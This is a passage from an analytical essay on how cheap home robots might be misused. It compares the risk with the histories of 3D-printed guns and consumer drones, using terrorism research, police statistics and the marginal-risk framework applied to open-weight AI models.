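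This reversal happens only if the defender can eventually cover every opening and full coverage blocks an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship under missile attack could ever do this, since interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. For swarms of drones, which can hover and take on several attackers in turn, they find it plausible but far from certain that defenders would eventually gain the advantage.

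Hobbyists with robots differ from the two sides in these models because more attackers don't automatically bring more defence. There are also too many places where a robot could hurt someone to guard them all. Physical attacks therefore seem likely to stay in the range where more resources favour the attacker. Defenders have better prospects against takeovers, because a robot's software has a finite number of flaws and one fix from the manufacturer can protect every machine of that model whose owner installs it. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that different automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders, but only if the manufacturer looks for them.

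### The case that intent and skill matter more than access

People who think wider access matters less than it seems can point to the weapons terrorists use. According to *Choose Your Weapon*, a summary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, historians note that modern terrorists rely almost exclusively on guns and bombs. Gabriel Koehler-Derrick and Daniel Milton examined more than 350 terrorist organisations and found that a group's goals and size help explain which of the two it favours. They argue that groups with few recruits are less likely to use guns in a campaign of violence, because guns put the attacker at greater risk than bombs do.

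Terrorist groups differ a good deal in the weapons they use. *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2007) examines a random sample of terrorist incidents. According to the Office of Justice Programs' abstract of the study, the Communist Combatant Cells used only explosives, while Hizballah and al-Fatah used most of the weapon types on the list. Only two groups chose incendiary devices.

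Lone attackers also appear to be conservative. Becker found that most chose civilian targets in areas they knew. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average American mass shooter as a lone man in his mid-thirties without particular expertise, and asks whether he would use a biological weapon instead of bullets. The same question applies to robots, since a robot takes time to learn to use and might fall over, while he already understands guns.

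A lack of hands-on skill is the other obstacle. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI finished the core tasks no more often than people without it. With robots, this obstacle should stop a larger share of the people who build a machine from parts than of those who buy one that already walks.

The terrorism research is decent evidence that attackers don't adopt a new tool merely because it exists. It is weaker evidence about what they will do once a tool is cheap and easy, because guns and bombs were among the easiest effective weapons to obtain throughout the period it covers. We can't tell from it whether attackers preferred those weapons or had nothing better. Becker attributes lone attackers' choice of targets partly to their relative weakness, which suggests that lack of means did restrict them. And if small groups avoid guns because they can't risk losing anyone,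 a machine that keeps its user at a distance would obviously appeal to them.

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Kyle Chan warns that AI may give small, non-expert groups capabilities once limited to sophisticated armies, including cheap drones or robots that find and strike targets by themselves. Qi Haotian broadly agrees but replies that the most serious risks come from combinations of factors, such as a more capable attacker, weak oversight and harm that spreads quickly. On this view, the number of capable people only partly determines the risk, because the same person with the same robot is more dangerous in some settings than in others.

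### How much harm is new?

A count of attacks with robots would overstate how much harm robots add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper about openly released AI models, provides the framework that most people in this debate now use. It has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, establishes how much of this harm already happens, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence that the new technology adds to the harm, assesses how easily society could defend against the added harm, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

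Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found that five left out at least one step entirely. They conclude that those studies don't by themselves show an added risk to society, but not that the studies were wrong.

The police and the courts already deal with people who try to injure a neighbour. A walking robot would let the attacker stay out of reach, and perhaps out of sight. It doesn't add much force, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour carries about 250 times the energy of 1X's Neo at a full run. The added risk therefore comes mainly from people who don't attack now because they fear being hurt or caught, and nobody knows how many there are.

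The nine in ten attackers who would have used another means may also change the total harm, because their attacks would happen anyway but could do more or less damage with a robot. If robots are less effective weapons than the knives or cars they replace, the switch could save lives, and if they are more effective, the added harm is greater than that of 0.1 extra attacks a year.

The estimated change in risk can depend on the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that analysts should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk compared with closed models and other technologies. OpenAI took a similar approach before releasing its own open-weight models, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and compared them with models that people could already use. According to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling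 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical biology knowledge, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. The release therefore added little on that test compared with those rivals, though it would have added more if no such models had existed.

Comparing each release only with the one before can miss a large increase in risk over many releases. If each of ten releases raises a risk by 20% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by about six. A comparison made at the time of release also can't establish how much harm may follow, since users can train a model further and weaken its safeguards (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). The same applies to a robot whose owner can replace its software.

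Zhang argues that evaluators should specify the attacker they have in mind, including the person's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. AI mainly improves the first two. Evaluators should estimate the risk from a hobbyist with a free weekend and a $5,000 robot separately from the risk from a funded group with a year to spare.

No reliable estimate yet exists of how much a larger number of capable people changes the risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it is still unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones. Researchers have studied robots far less.

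### Why rare intent can still matter

Because the formula is a product, a tenfold rise in N has the same effect as a tenfold rise in p. Rare intent can therefore keep the number of attacks low even as wider access makes it grow. The share of people who want to hurt strangers probably changes slowly, but the number who can get a robot to follow a stranger around could grow a hundredfold in a few years. Even if attacks remain few because p is tiny, we should expect many more than before.

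This reply works best for severe harms. If p is one in 200 million and an attack injures one person, even a very large N adds few injuries compared with ordinary crime. In Righetti's estimate, p is about one in 12 million, but there are still around 2,000 expected deaths a year today because a successful attack that became an epidemic might kill 2.5 million people.

Copying is a bigger problem for the sceptics. The 63% in the worked example was calculated as if attacks were independent, but a widely reported success shows others that the method works. Bostrom expects more people to choose a destructive act once the idea is familiar. Suppose each successful attack inspires, on average, r further successes. One original success then leads to an average of 1 / (1 − r) in total, counting itself, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the series continues until defences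 improve or interest fades. These values of r are invented, and nobody knows the real one for robots.

Software makes attacks easier to copy. A bomber who learns from another bomber still has to build a bomb, but someone who gets hold of a working robot program only has to run it. The imitator's s may be close to the original attacker's, even if the imitator is much less skilled.

The preference for familiar weapons may also be temporary. Dynamite was once an unfamiliar product for builders, and it became a standard weapon after a few people showed what it could do. Habit delays the adoption of new weapons, which helps defenders, but the delay can end abruptly. The sceptics are probably right that most people who want to hurt someone will keep using what they know for the next few years, but their argument is much less reassuring for a time when robots are as common as cars.

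### Many small harms or a few very large ones?

Cheap robots are likely to cause many small harms. A robot hurts people one at a time and only within its reach, so harming more people takes more time or more robots. It also has to recharge, people can run away from it, and the harm doesn't spread by itself. If 10 million people owned robots, there would probably be many minor injuries, some serious ones and occasional deliberate attacks, most of them not much worse than what people already do to each other.

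If each successful robot attack kills one person, it would take 2,000 successful attacks a year to match Righetti's 2,000 expected deaths. With the illustrative p of one in 100,000 and s of 0.01, that would require 20 billion capable people, more than twice Earth's population. With s at 0.1, it would still require 2 billion.

To cause harm on a very large scale with robots, one person would have to control a great many of them at once. A thousand of Unitree's cheapest walking humanoids would cost about $4.9 million, so a hobbyist would have to take over other people's machines. Those robots would need to share the same flaw, be connected to the internet, be strong enough to injure people, and stay under the intruder's control long enough to do so before anyone switched them off. Even then, the number of victims would be roughly proportional to the number of robots. Private owners have perhaps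 tens of thousands of robots today, some of them desktop models that can hardly hurt anyone, so the attack would be terrible but would harm far fewer people than an epidemic.

A robot might also give its owner access to something far more dangerous than the robot itself. A robot with good hands, directed by an agent that knows the procedure, could in principle do the manual laboratory work that most novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed to finish. The access effect would then apply to harms with no natural limit, which make Bostrom's second kind of technology so dangerous. Today's robots are far from able to do this work, because they still often fail at precise tasks and laboratory work requires many such steps in a row without a mistake. Even at a 99% success rate per step, a 200-step procedure would succeed only 13% of the time. An attacker working at home would also have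 to obtain the equipment and materials.

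## What did home 3D printing do to the supply of weapons?

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital file by laying down thin layers of material, usually plastic. Hobbyists print toys, spare parts and robot legs, and since 2013 some have printed guns. Most American states allow people to print guns for personal use, while many other countries treat it as a serious crime.

Printed guns are a useful comparison for home robots because they have a thirteen-year record. Politicians, journalists and the inventor made confident forecasts at the beginning, and police have since counted at least some of the guns that were found.

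### The forecasts of 2013

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, posted online the files for printing a plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them 100,000 times in the first two days, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The State Department then told the group to treat the files as subject to arms-export rules. Wilson removed them from his site, but he had no control over the copies people had already downloaded.

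US senator Chuck Schumer warned that a terrorist or a felon could now "open a gun factory in their garage" (Peteritas, Governing). Mother Jones (2013) wrote that any printer, including $1,000 models, could already work as a miniature weapons plant. The BBC's *Downloads for 3D-printed Liberator gun reach 100,000* reported that Leland Yee, a Californian state senator, wanted a law to stop people making printed guns. Two British reporters took the parts of a printed Liberator onto a Eurostar train, and commentators began to discuss hijackings and assassinations. Wilson also expected large consequences, but he welcomed them. *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that he declared gun control dead.

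Michael Weinberg thought the talk of 3D-printed guns was hype. He said people were confusing the cheap printers then reaching homes with the machines, costing tens of thousands of dollars, that Defense Distributed had used for its prototypes. He thought anyone with that much money had better ways to set up a gun factory at home.

Weinberg was right for several years, and the feared hijackings never happened. The Liberator fired one shot at a time and broke after a few. *Printing Violence* (2025), from the American gun control group Everytown, calls it more of a theoretical threat than a practical one.

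The fear of guns that metal detectors miss took eight and a half years to come true in a documented case. *Privately Made Firearms*, a report by the US federal firearms agency, ATF, describes a November 2021 search of a Wisconsin house where agents found a working printed pistol that did not set off an airport-grade detector, the first such seizure on record. Its owner was a convicted felon who printed guns in his basement and traded them for methamphetamine. Schumer had described such a man almost exactly, but he was wrong about how soon such people would appear and how many there would be.

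In 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and police say he probably used a printed gun, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). Because the United States has more guns than people, the printer probably mattered more for making the weapon hard to trace than for making the killing possible. Wilson told Reason that he had predicted for years that a prominent shooting with a printed gun would be decisive for his movement. "And it didn't happen," he said. Legislators did eventually react, and in May 2026 New York passed a law that could require printers to block attempts to make guns.

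### Why reliable guns took years

The Liberator files showed that a printed gun could fire, but the 100,000 people who downloaded them did not get a reliable weapon. That took better designs, cheaper printers and a lot of testing, which is slow because someone has to print the gun, assemble it, fire it and see what breaks.

Hobbyists did most of this work. Everytown describes online groups that test designs before release, publish them and help one another when a build goes wrong. It cites a 2023 count of more than 1,000 designs in about 2,100 places online. Sharing sped up in 2019 and surged in 2021 and 2022, and designers moved to more reliable types. Printers became much cheaper in the same period. One activist told Reason that she paid $200 for her printer and printed a gun within two hours of its arrival.

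It is hard to say when printed guns became reliable. The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, interviewed by the trade publication 3D Printing Industry, picks out 2013 and 2020 as the landmarks. That suggests an adaptation buffer of about seven years between the first public files and a gun that a determined person could make at home and depend on. The buffer would surely have been longer without hobbyists, because a member of an online group can start from a design that dozens of strangers have already broken and repaired, instead of having to find every fault alone.

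Most of those strangers did not want to arm criminals. Veilleux-Lepage says the community is close to far-right circles online but is not itself far-right, and that it includes libertarians, survivalists and transgender people who want to defend themselves. Many of its leading figures have denounced extremists' use of their work. But designers who publish an improvement can't choose who benefits from it, and some designers don't want to. According to Everytown, prominent designers have celebrated online when police recovered their designs from crimes.

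People disagree about how much skill it still takes to make a 3D-printed gun. Reason's reporter put together two in a couple of hours and concluded that most people could do the same. Dass (2024), in *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, says that making one takes a lot of time and considerable skill, and the quality depends heavily on the maker. The reporter had an expert supervising him, and one of his guns still needed more work. A British extremist without such help failed to make anything resembling a firearm, though a court convicted him of terrorism offences. The novices in the biology laboratory trial had much the same trouble, because good instructions didn't make up for their lack of practice.

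### Plots, arrests and one attack

Veilleux-Lepage studied how right-wing extremists used this technology for the counter-terrorism journal of the US military academy at West Point. He searched newspapers in six languages every day and added court records, police documents and the suspects' own writings. He included a case if someone with a right-wing motive clearly intended to print guns or gun accessories, even if that person had only collected the files.

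By June 2024 he had 35 cases, and he later told 3D Printing Industry that the number had reached 42. Two of the 35 date from 2017 to 2019, four from 2020, eight each from 2021 and 2022, and eleven from 2023. In twelve cases the suspects had only files. Police or journalists linked 19 cases to a violent plot, and in 13 of those a printed gun was the only kind of firearm the plotters had in mind. The printer may have made a real difference for these people. But in at least six of the 23 cases in which someone tried to make or obtain a printed gun, the people involved already had ordinary guns and seem to have wanted printed ones as a supplement or a symbol.

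Dass's separate database shows more clearly how such cases end. It covers 165 cases of every kind from 2013 to March 2024. Of these, 60% were ordinary crime and 15% had links to terrorism. In the far-right cases, one person fired a gun, and police stopped the other 19 suspects or groups before they fired one.

The one extremist attack in Dass's data took place in Halle, Germany, in 2019. The gunman failed to get into a synagogue and killed two people nearby. One of his homemade guns malfunctioned, which Dass believes limited the number of victims. According to 3D Printing Industry, the weapons did not need their printed parts to work, so the attack might have gone much the same way without a printer.

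Both collections include only people whom police or journalists noticed, so they are a poor guide to how many extremists own printed guns. They are more reliable for attacks, because a shooting is hard to overlook. National laws also affect the totals. Britain accounts for nine of Veilleux-Lepage's 35 cases, but three of the nine involved only files, which British prosecutors can treat as terrorist material when there is an ideological motive.

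The Halle gunman wrote that he wanted to prove improvised weapons work. He largely failed, yet several later plotters had copies of his manifesto, and Dass thinks the far right regards the attack as a success worth imitating. Jihadists have hardly tried printed guns. According to Dass, they tend to copy methods that have already worked, and in the Middle East and North Africa they can easily buy conventional weapons. The jihadist case supports the view that attackers are conservative in their choice of weapons, but Halle suggests that even a largely failed attack can be enough to inspire imitators.

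### What the American figures count

Reports on printed guns often cite federal counts of privately made firearms, which journalists call ghost guns. These are guns made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer, usually without a serial number. American police recovered 1,629 suspected ones in crimes and reported them to ATF in 2017, compared with 27,490 in 2023, about 17 times as many.

Most of that increase probably has little to do with printing. ATF says the guns that police first identified typically came from kits, which companies sold to buyers who finished and assembled the weapon themselves. The total also includes conversion devices, illegal attachments that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. ATF gives separate figures for these from 2019, so it is possible to subtract them:

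| Year | All privately made firearms reported to ATF | Conversion devices among them | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | No separate figure | |
| 2018 | 2,648 | No separate figure | |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The overall total levelled off in 2023, and the remainder fell by about 11%. Conversion devices hid that fall.

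Incomplete reporting also distorts the figures. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and many were still learning to recognise these weapons. ATF attributes the rise partly to their growing awareness, and believes that police recovered many more of the guns than they reported. The figures therefore probably understate how many such guns there were and overstate how fast the number grew. ATF's tracing system had no proper fields for recording printed guns until August 2024, so the earlier figures can't show how many of the weapons were printed.

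Privately made firearms, including those built from kits, were only 4% of the crime guns that ATF traced from 2017 to 2023, according to Everytown (2026). About 5,800 of the 92,702 traces of privately made firearms, or 6%, involved a homicide or another violent offence.

The statistics do show one sign of wider access, a rise in the number of weapons held by juveniles. Where ATF knew the possessor's age, 1,118 of the weapons reported from 2017 to 2021 had belonged to someone under 18, compared with 2,397 of those reported in 2022 and 2023. Juveniles' share of the total also rose, from 3.8% to 6%, which better reporting alone doesn't easily explain. Teenagers can't buy a handgun in a shop, so they have more to gain than most people from a gun they can get without an age check.

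In July 2026, police arrested a 15-year-old after a shooting that left three people dead at a food festival in Seattle. *15-year-old arrested at Seattle food festival shooting* (Johnson and Rush, 2026) reports that he had a ghost gun made by Polymer80. Lawsuits and state bans had put Polymer80, which sold gun kits, out of business two years earlier. Because the gun came from a kit company, the case is not evidence about 3D printing, but it does show that weapons can stay in circulation for years after the seller has gone.

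### Counting printed guns alone

The best American count of printed guns comes from city police departments. Everytown found 20 cities with five full years of data. WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reports that those cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. New York City alone recovered 33 in 2023 and 123 in 2024.

A tenfold rise in four years means average growth of nearly 80% a year. In The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), Everytown's Nick Suplina says recoveries in some cities are doubling or tripling annually, which reminds him of the early years of kit guns. He could be right, but the numbers are still small. Police in Everytown's full set of about 50 cities recover some 70,000 crime guns a year, so printed guns were probably around 1% of what police found in the 20 cities.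 Part of the growth may also be due to better recognition of printed guns.

Printers have spread much further than printed guns have. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, an industry body, told ABC News that the number of printers worldwide has grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. That hundredfold rise took about fourteen years. The federal gun figures cover six years and the city figures four, both for the United States only, so the growth rates should not be compared directly. As a rough upper estimate, if police worldwide recovered thirty times as many printed guns as those 20 cities did in 2024, the total would be about 10,000 a year, or one for every 300 printers. Since one printer can make many guns, the share of owners who arm criminals must be smaller than that.

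When kits became harder to get, some would-be buyers evidently turned to printers, but there is little sign that most of them did. Police recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024, while recoveries of printed guns grew (Everytown, 2025). In New York, police seized 304 ghost guns by 10 August 2024, 168 by the same date in 2025 and 199 in 2026. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that police said they were still finding more printed guns, yet the total was a third lower than two years before. Printing is more work than finishing a kit, and that seems to have deterred many people.

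Everytown says that gun homicides and recoveries of crime guns of all kinds have been falling nationally. Whatever printed guns have added to American gun violence so far has been too small to reverse that decline, though gun deaths might have fallen faster without them.

### Where guns are hard to buy

An American who wants a gun and can pass a background check has little practical reason to print one. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, another gun-control group, told WUFT that printed guns are growing fastest in the places with the strongest gun laws. Countries with stricter laws should likewise see faster growth. Dass estimates that an illegal gun costs about £5,000 on the European black market, while a printed one costs a few hundred pounds at most. But printing a gun is harder in Europe, because Americans can legally buy most of the components without a check and print only the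 rest. Much of Europe restricts those components too, so makers there depend on designs that avoid them.

Privately made guns and printed parts have also turned up in Canada and New Zealand, which both have stricter gun laws than the United States. Ontario's tracing programme received five privately made firearms in 2020 and 213 in 2023, although that count again includes guns that were not printed. In New Zealand, police seized 67 illegal firearms and 1,489 printed parts in one week of October 2026, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026).

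Parts are much easier to count than working weapons, so hundreds of seized items probably include far fewer usable weapons. Police searched a house near Christchurch and found five printers, one of them running. New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) lists more than 350 printed parts from that address but only five fully operational printed guns. The police point out that the rest might have become guns later.

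The police believe that this workshop belonged to a syndicate and that the guns were for sale. If so, its customers didn't need to know anything about printing. That makes it harder to estimate how many people are capable of an attack, because one maker with the skill can supply many people who have none. Laws that make guns scarce also make such a business more profitable.

Rebels in Myanmar had the strongest reason to print guns, because they had very few weapons and faced a professional army after the 2021 coup. Printed guns helped them train and carry out ambushes. According to a report cited by Reason magazine, they captured better guns from soldiers in those ambushes. Like most buyers in the United States, they apparently preferred factory-made weapons when they could get them.

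In the United States, where guns were already plentiful, printing therefore seems to have given people who would fail a background check, or who feared leaving a record, one more way to get a gun. In countries with few guns, it seems to have created a new source of supply, which is still small but could matter more because other guns are scarce.

### A guided rocket for $96

In March 2026, an independent engineer published plans for a small, shoulder-fired guided rocket and a video of a prototype. He had made the prototype with a home 3D printer and consumer electronics, and said it cost $96. Ynetnews' *This dirt-cheap 3D-printed missile is raising red flags for security agencies worldwide* compares this with the American Stinger missile, which costs about $480,000, and presents the project as a sign that advanced weapons are coming within everyone's reach.

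The price comparison is misleading because the Stinger is a tested weapon that can bring down aircraft, while Ynetnews reports no test of the prototype against any target. Ynetnews also describes the wider system for finding aircraft and guiding the rocket towards them as a proposal. The engineer showed that one person can assemble something with the form and some of the electronics of a guided weapon for very little money, but not that it would hit anything or do much damage if it did.

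The alarm in the Ynetnews report comes from unnamed security officials and experts, and the report mentions no arrest, ban or order to remove the files. In 2013, by contrast, the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed within days.

The rocket is roughly where the Liberator was in May 2013, with a prototype, public files and much press attention. If the Liberator is any guide, attacks with such rockets won't come this year, but they will come eventually, even if the next few years are quiet. A guided rocket is much harder to perfect than a pistol and far more dangerous to test, so the wait could well be longer than seven years. But its makers can get help from AI agents, which the gun designers of 2013 didn't have.

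### What carries over to robots

In 2013, people mistakenly treated a first prototype as a finished product. They could make the same mistake with home-built robots such as Hugging Face's printable legs, which are still experimental.

Factory-built robots have more in common with gun kits than with printed guns. Kits put far more homemade guns on American streets than printers did, because a company had already done the difficult part. A finished robot dog with an AI agent to program it gives beginners a similar shortcut. What beginners can buy and use within a day is therefore a better early warning of misuse than the number of designs online. Kit buyers already knew what they wanted a gun for, but robots have no established criminal use, so uptake among criminals will probably stay low until somebody demonstrates a use that works.

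Someone has to be present to fire a printed gun. That person risks being injured, seen or arrested, and has to be willing to shoot someone at close range. A robot's operator can be in another room or another country, and with a capable enough AI agent might not have to steer the robot at all. For now this gives an attacker only a modest advantage, because consumer robots are much less effective weapons than guns.

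Robots can also improve after they are sold, because a better control program can reach thousands of them overnight. When a hobbyist corrected a fault in the design of a printed gun, everyone who wanted the improvement had to print and assemble the gun again. The seven-year delay is therefore probably too long for abilities that depend mainly on software, such as finding a way through an unfamiliar building. It is a better guide for hands, motors and batteries, which people still have to build and physically test. Manufacturers can also use updates to correct dangerous flaws, while nobody could correct or recall the Liberator files.

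In 19 of the 20 far-right cases, police stepped in before anyone fired. That may be the most reassuring part of the record, and also the part that applies least to robots and AI. In many countries making a gun is a crime in itself, so police who hear of a printed gun can arrest its maker without proving that he planned to use it. Owning a robot dog and asking an AI agent to program it is legal, so police would have to find evidence of intent, such as threats or messages. Until the attack began, the owner would look like any other hobbyist.

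## What happened when drones became cheap?

Police faced the problem of harmless-looking drone owners years before anyone could buy a humanoid robot for the home. A consumer drone is a small flying robot, usually with four rotors, a camera and a computer that keeps it steady. Hobbyists have bought millions of drones and improved them with shared software, which makes drones the nearest precedent for home robots. Americans have registered well over a million, according to Flying's *FBI: Drones Part of Alleged Plot at White House UFC Event* (2026).

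Armies and armed groups now routinely use cheap drones as weapons. Lone attackers and criminals in peaceful countries have hardly ever managed to hurt anyone with one. Careless owners have caused many alarms and a few collisions.

### From model aircraft to weapons

People considered misusing model aircraft before drones existed. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, explored using a remote-controlled helicopter. The cult did not use one in the attack. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) reports that an American hobbyist fired a handgun from a remote-controlled helicopter in 2008. Neither case led to much further use of model helicopters as weapons, perhaps because they are hard to fly.

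Flight-control software made drones easy to fly. It reads the drone's motion sensors and adjusts the speed of each motor many times a second to keep the drone level, so the pilot only has to steer. Some hobbyists published their programs for anyone to use and improve, while companies built similar software into drones that a beginner could fly on the first day. One of them, the Chinese manufacturer DJI, now has about 70% of the world's consumer drone market.

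The first insurgents with drones got them from a state. Hezbollah was flying Iranian-made drones over Israel by 2004. The Islamic State showed that a group could get drones without a state's help. Its fighters used consumer drones to scout a major Syrian air base before capturing it in 2014, only a few years after such drones went on sale. They later used drones to direct artillery, drop explosives and film the results for propaganda. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) note in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that the group also used open-source software (this Righetti is a roboticist, not the author of the bioterrorism estimate).

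Ukraine did the same thing on the scale of a national army. Ukrainian manufacturers widely use an open, originally civilian flight-control program in drones that destroy themselves on impact. Both sides have also had to keep changing their drones. When jamming cut the radio link between pilot and drone, Russia began flying some drones on a fibre-optic cable, and newer models use AI to follow a target. Paterson and Khalil don't expect domestic extremists to match any of this, but they think the war has shown how far people can modify a commercial drone with ordinary components.

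### How many armed groups use them

*What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. A village militia and a transnational cartel each count as one group, so the figure measures how widely drone attacks have spread, not how much damage they do.

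Once drone attacks begin in a country, they can spread very fast. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian (2026). The Colombian defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. Within about two years, almost every major armed group in the country went from having no armed drones to using them. In Africa, analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, according to ADF Magazine. Even so, *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa.

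Printed guns took about seven years to become dependable. Colombia's armed groups needed much less time with drones, mainly because they could buy a machine that already flew well. They also had explosives, money, territory where they could test drones without police interrupting, and members who could practise on a real enemy every week. A hobbyist with a grudge can buy the same drone but has none of these other advantages.

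### Why individual attackers lagged behind

The best count for peaceful countries comes from Stijn Willem van 't Land, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University who searched public sources for cases in the Netherlands and the wider West. He found 34 attacks or attempted attacks involving drones from 2010 to 2025, according to Leiden University's *How realistic is a drone attack in the Netherlands?* (2026). Eight were in 2024 and eight in 2025. The other 18 were spread over the previous fourteen years, an average of about 1.3 a year.

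In 25 of the 34 cases, the perpetrators meant the drone itself to do the damage, according to the full report by van 't Land (2026). More than half of the plots were never carried out. Police and security services stopped many of them, and operators' technical errors ruined some of the others. Successful attacks were rare, and deaths were even rarer.

Other weapons were far more common than drones. The Netherlands alone had 1,534 attacks or attempted attacks with explosives in 2025, according to the Dutch government's *Dealing with attacks involving explosives*. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the EU that year, including failed and foiled ones, and describes most as relatively simple. Stabbings (15) and bombings (11) were the most common, according to Security Management. Drones aren't listed as a method, although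 a plot to fly a bomb somewhere might count as a bombing. In the United States, firearms featured in 69% of extremist plots and attacks in 2025, according to WaterISAC's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the U.S.*

These figures also give a rough upper limit on how often drone owners turn to violence. The West has eight incidents a year, and more than a million drones are registered in the United States alone, so there is fewer than one incident a year per 125,000 drones. The real rate is probably lower, because the incidents come from several countries while the drone count covers only one. This estimate leaves out undiscovered plots, but a successful attack would be hard to miss.

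Van 't Land gives three main reasons. A drone attack takes knowledge of explosives and planning as well as flying, many Western countries tightly control the materials, and most attackers have easier options, such as a gun, a vehicle or a bomb placed by hand. The last reason is probably the most important, because someone who can leave a bomb on a doorstep has little reason to fly it there. A lack of explosives can't be stopping every criminal, since one small country had more than 1,500 explosions and attempts in a year.

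A drone lets an attacker act from a distance and get over fences, which fits van 't Land's finding that perpetrators mostly aim drones at heavily protected people and places. But consumer models can carry only a small payload, which Dass considers their main drawback. Dass thinks the panic after a drone attack could be far greater than the physical damage, so an attacker who wants attention might accept the small payload.

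Some killers have used drones only to scout their targets, then attacked with guns. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 surveyed his targets with a drone beforehand, as did the attacker in one of the two attempts on Donald Trump's life in 2024. The added risk from the drone in such cases is hard to judge but probably small, since people have long scouted targets on foot.

Organised criminals mostly use drones for deliveries. Europol has found that they increasingly use them to smuggle drugs and other contraband, according to the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*, and American prosecutors have won convictions against people who flew contraband into a federal prison in West Virginia (Justice Department, 2025). Organised criminals played only a limited part in the attacks that van 't Land collected. Drug gangs in peaceful countries have money, technical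 help and many enemies, so their limited use of drones in attacks is decent evidence that drones are still an inconvenient way to kill somebody.

### Did 2025 and 2026 change that?

The number of attempts has risen. If the average were still 1.3 incidents a year, a year with eight or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 years. Closer attention from police and journalists may explain part of the increase, since a drone found in a suspect's garage is now reported in the news, but it is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase.

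The outcomes have changed much less:

| Date | Place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Pennsylvania | The drone crashed before it reached an electrical substation |
| 2024 | Arizona | Police arrested a teenager who was planning to attack a parade |
| 2024 | Tennessee | Police arrested a man before he could attack a power station, and he later pleaded guilty |
| October 2025 | Belgium | Police foiled a plot against the prime minister and other politicians |
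| November 2025 | Queensland, Australia | Police arrested seven people |
| June 2026 | Washington, D.C. | The FBI arrested suspects before an event at the White House |

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the Pennsylvania case, and Dass and Paterson and Khalil together cover the next four. In the last and most serious case, a grand jury indicted eight men in July over an alleged plot to kill officials and spectators at a cage-fighting show on the White House grounds, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies* (2026). Prosecutors say the group set out to gather supplies that included drones. The charges are unproven, and DroneXL (2026) points out that the earlier criminal complaints mention guns and marked-up maps but no explosive drone confirmed to have been built. According to the Associated Press's *8 men indicted in planned drone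 and sniper attack on White House* (2026), it is not clear from the court records how close the men came to being able to carry out the plan.

Investigators broke that case open only after a parent's tip, according to Small Wars Journal's *FBI Warns Battlefield Drone Tactics Are Coming Home* (2026). That is less reassuring than the arrests, because a loner gives a parent or an informant far fewer chances to notice something than eight people in online chat groups do. Several of van 't Land's suspects had a technical or cybersecurity background, which suggests that drone attacks have so far needed special knowledge. AI agents may now supply some of it.

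The FBI's deputy director, Chris Raia, said in July that it was "only a matter of time" before battlefield-style drone attacks reached the United States. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point likewise expects the war in Ukraine to bring a new burst of terrorist drone activity. So far, attempts have increased, but none has succeeded in a peaceful country. Leiden University mentions a businessman who was recently killed by a drone in Russia, but Russia is at war and has many people with combat experience of drones, so his death is weak evidence about the risk in Belgium or Arizona. It does show that a drone can be used to kill one person outside the battlefield. With eight attempts a year instead of one, a first success in a peaceful country looks likely within several years, even if each attempt has only a small chance.

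### Careless owners

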